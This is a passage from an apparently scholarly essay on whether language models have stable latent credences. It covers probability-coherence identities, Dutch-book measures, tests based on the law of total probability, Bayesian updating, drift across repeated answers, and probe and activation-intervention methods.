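Zhu and Griffiths tested these identities on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. They asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" in separate prompts, then combined the answers into eight identities. The two balanced identities were near zero. Those with one surplus term deviated from zero, and those with two deviated more, as in people. Larger models deviated less.

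Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a constant answer of 0.5 would produce a similar pattern, with deviations of 0.5 for one surplus term and 1 for two. Deviations well below these values indicate that the answers carry information about the events.

They also compare Costello and Watts's model with one in which a reasoner draws $N$ mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior belief. If the prior is symmetric with strength $\beta$, the average estimate is

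$$\frac{N P + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

This is Costello and Watts's formula with $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$. Eight samples and a uniform prior ($\beta = 1$) give exactly the averages in the table above. The identities therefore cannot show whether a reasoner misreads its evidence or sensibly hedges because it has little. Zhu and Griffiths favour the sampling account for language models, but say their results do not distinguish the two.

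Li and colleagues also asked whether each label did not apply, and whether one of the other two did, which allows a sharper check. Because exactly one of three labels is right, coherent answers must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for its complement. Jev's three single-label probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. In Costello and Watts's formula this total is $1 + d$, so $d$ would be 0.14. The table compares the formula's predictions at that value with Jev's average answers.

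| Statement | Coherent average | Formula with $d = 0.14$ | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 |

The formula fits the first row by construction. It also predicts the "Y or Z" average almost exactly, but misses the average for "not X", even though "not X" describes the same event. So some of Jev's incoherence looks like symmetric noise around coherent probabilities, and some comes from the wording of negations.

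Qwen's first-token probabilities do not fit the formula, because those for its three labels added up to only 0.71 and $1 + d$ can't be less than 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen answered "no" both to a statement and to its negation. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen to state its probabilities in text, the two probabilities added up to more than 1 on average.

| System | Average gap between P(X) + P(not X) and 1 | Average of P(X) + P(not X) |
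|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 |

A single credence in Qwen could produce both sets of answers only if two quite different distortions affected it. That is possible, but a researcher who pooled only one kind of answer would miss the other.

Random variation between repeats accounts for a gap of only about 0.013 for Jev. The effect of wording is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060, about as much as its negation gap.

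### Does pooling remove the incoherence?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate conversations, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. These probabilities are incoherent because they sum to 123%. Someone who took them as fair prices would pay $1.23 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1, and would lose 23 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

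Averaging over prompts reduces this measure of incoherence whether or not a credence exists. For any fixed set of bets, the guaranteed profit is linear in the prices, so the largest guaranteed profit over all sets of bets up to a given size is convex in the prices. Jensen's inequality therefore applies, as it does to the log score. Suppose the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1.2 under one wording and 0.8 under another. Each pair allows a guaranteed profit of 0.2, but their average allows none.

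A fall in incoherence is thus no better evidence of a latent credence than a fall in the Brier score. Averaging makes even random numbers between 0 and 1 more coherent, because their averages approach 0.5, so the averages for an event and its negation add up to about 1. But the averages for three mutually exclusive labels would add up to about 1.5, so a test with three or more options would reveal this effect of averaging.

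The useful question is whether any incoherence remains after wording errors cancel. Potash designed his test to answer it. His prompts contain records, such as how often a news source's past reports were correct, from which the model must infer something hidden, such as whether the source is careful. For example, if the source is careful with probability 0.258, and a claim is true with probability 0.114 in that case and 0.374 otherwise, the probability of the claim must be

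$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. For four of the seven models, the 95% interval for the persistent part of the gap between the direct and calculated answers excluded zero. In log-odds, this part was 0.35 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.27 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It varied from item to item and had no consistent direction, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was zero, with an interval reaching 0.14.

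A coherent credence with wording noise would produce Opus's result, but so could a model that calculates the right answer each time. On the simpler synthetic problems in which the prompt stated every number, all seven models had average gaps of at most 0.055. On longer claims made up of several parts, Haiku's average gap was 0.38 even though the prompt stated every number. Coherent mistakes are more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were 0.34 from the truth on average but only 0.08 from the answers calculated from its answers about the parts. Some of that distance from the truth reflects how the model turns words like "usually" into numbers. It evidently does this consistently across separate conversations, which is modest evidence of a stable state or habit behind the answers.

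Potash's identity can also detect a case that the addition identities miss, in which a model adopts one of two coherent but opposite views at random in each conversation.

| | P(Z) | P(X if Z) | P(X if not Z) | P(X), calculated | P(X), asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| View 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

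Averages of coherent views satisfy every identity that only adds and subtracts probabilities, so testing whether noise cancels in those identities would not detect the mixture. The law of total probability also multiplies probabilities, and the averages violate it badly.

These tests require separate conversations, because within one dialogue a model can fit later answers to earlier ones. They also require unfamiliar problems. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of a well-known test of the conjunction fallacy and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five recent models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases. But when a larger dose of something should have changed the probability in a known direction, 28% to 33% of their answers went the wrong way.

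Recalibration does not help with this. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that common methods for lowering calibration error left structural violations unchanged, and that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

### Updating on evidence

A credence should also change according to Bayes' rule, which fixes a claim's new probability from its old probability and the probability of the evidence given the claim. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates deviate from this rule when evidence is presented in different ways. The updates were nearly Bayesian for some presentations, but for others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

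The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. This is another case where a researcher looking for a credence may have to choose between the more accurate answer and the one that fits better with the model's other answers.

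Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities stay stable when it gets no new evidence. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation, with its previous answers visible. Its own answers are not evidence, so its probabilities should not drift systematically. The probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, then settled.

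A process can settle on a number that did not exist beforehand. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls has no systematic drift and always settles, but at a different value in each run, anywhere between 0 and 1. The test of a prior credence is therefore whether separate runs settle on the same value. Kim and colleagues also found that starting with five answers sampled from the model in the ordinary way largely prevented the drift.

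### Evidence from inside the model

Thomson's overlapping causes can produce answers that agree across prompts and predict held-out decisions, so some of the evidence has to come from the model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking there because researchers can read and alter every internal value. Paying people for accurate forecasts, a standard way of eliciting honest credences, has no clear equivalent for a language model. They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

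- **Accuracy:** the state tracks the truth, at least on matters where the model should know it.
- **Coherence:** its values for logically related claims fit together.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in producing its answers.

A pooled answer can be accurate, and even fairly coherent, when no single state in the model corresponds to it. The criteria of uniformity and use are harder to meet by averaging alone. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* presents its comparison of stated probabilities with decisions as a way to test use without examining the model's internal states.

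A researcher could test for a latent credence by training a probe on the model's activations under one family of prompts, then applying it to the same questions under the other family. Suppose the three Canberra wordings again give answers of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81. If the model has a stable credence, the probe should give about 0.73 under each wording. If it has none, the probe's output may vary as much as the answers do.

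A probe trained on statements labeled true or false learns to estimate the truth, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* warns that such labels bring in outside information. A probe trained on the model's pooled answers avoids this, but it might learn only which topics tend to get high answers. As a control, a similar probe can be trained to predict another model's pooled answers. If the second probe does equally well, it has picked up something about the questions rather than the first model's credence.

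Existing probe results provide only indirect evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' internal beliefs, as read by probes, with the beliefs they stated while playing games. In early rounds the internal beliefs changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated ones, but the updating deteriorated as games went on. This suggests that stated answers can distort a more orderly internal quantity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that at most 0.206% of pairs of statements had exactly coherent readings. But its tolerance was one part in 100 million, so a tiny reading error could make a coherent pair look incoherent.

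Changing the model's activations would give stronger evidence than reading a credence from them with a probe. Suppose a researcher shifts the activations in the direction that the probe associates with higher credence, by an amount that should add 1 to the log-odds. If one credence drives all the answers, they should move together.

| Question | Before | After, if one credence drives the answers |
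|---|---|---|
| Further south, first wording | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Further south, second wording | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Further south, third wording | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Is Canberra further north? | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| An unrelated question | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last two rows help rule out a direction that merely makes "yes" more likely, which would raise all five numbers. If the direction represents a credence, the same shift should also change the model's choices, for instance by making it accept bets on Canberra at worse odds. If the answers instead have overlapping causes, changing one piece of information, such as the model's estimate of Canberra's latitude, should strongly affect the answers to wordings that use it and barely affect the others.

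### Tests still to run

Nobody appears to have run three of these tests: comparisons between prompt families with many wordings of each, controls that give the same prompt families to other models, and interventions that check whether changing one internal state changes a whole set of related answers. They would be most informative if run on the same questions, because a model could pass any one of them for a reason other than having a latent credence.

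The family test would cost little, since Potash's questions are public and his runs of about 1,600 prompts cost between $1 and $70 per model. His three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that") all belong to one family of direct questions. A researcher could add a second family, such as bets or true-or-false statements, and check whether the persistent incoherence in one family also appears in the other. The interventions need a model with open weights, whereas Potash accessed all seven of his models through their providers' interfaces.
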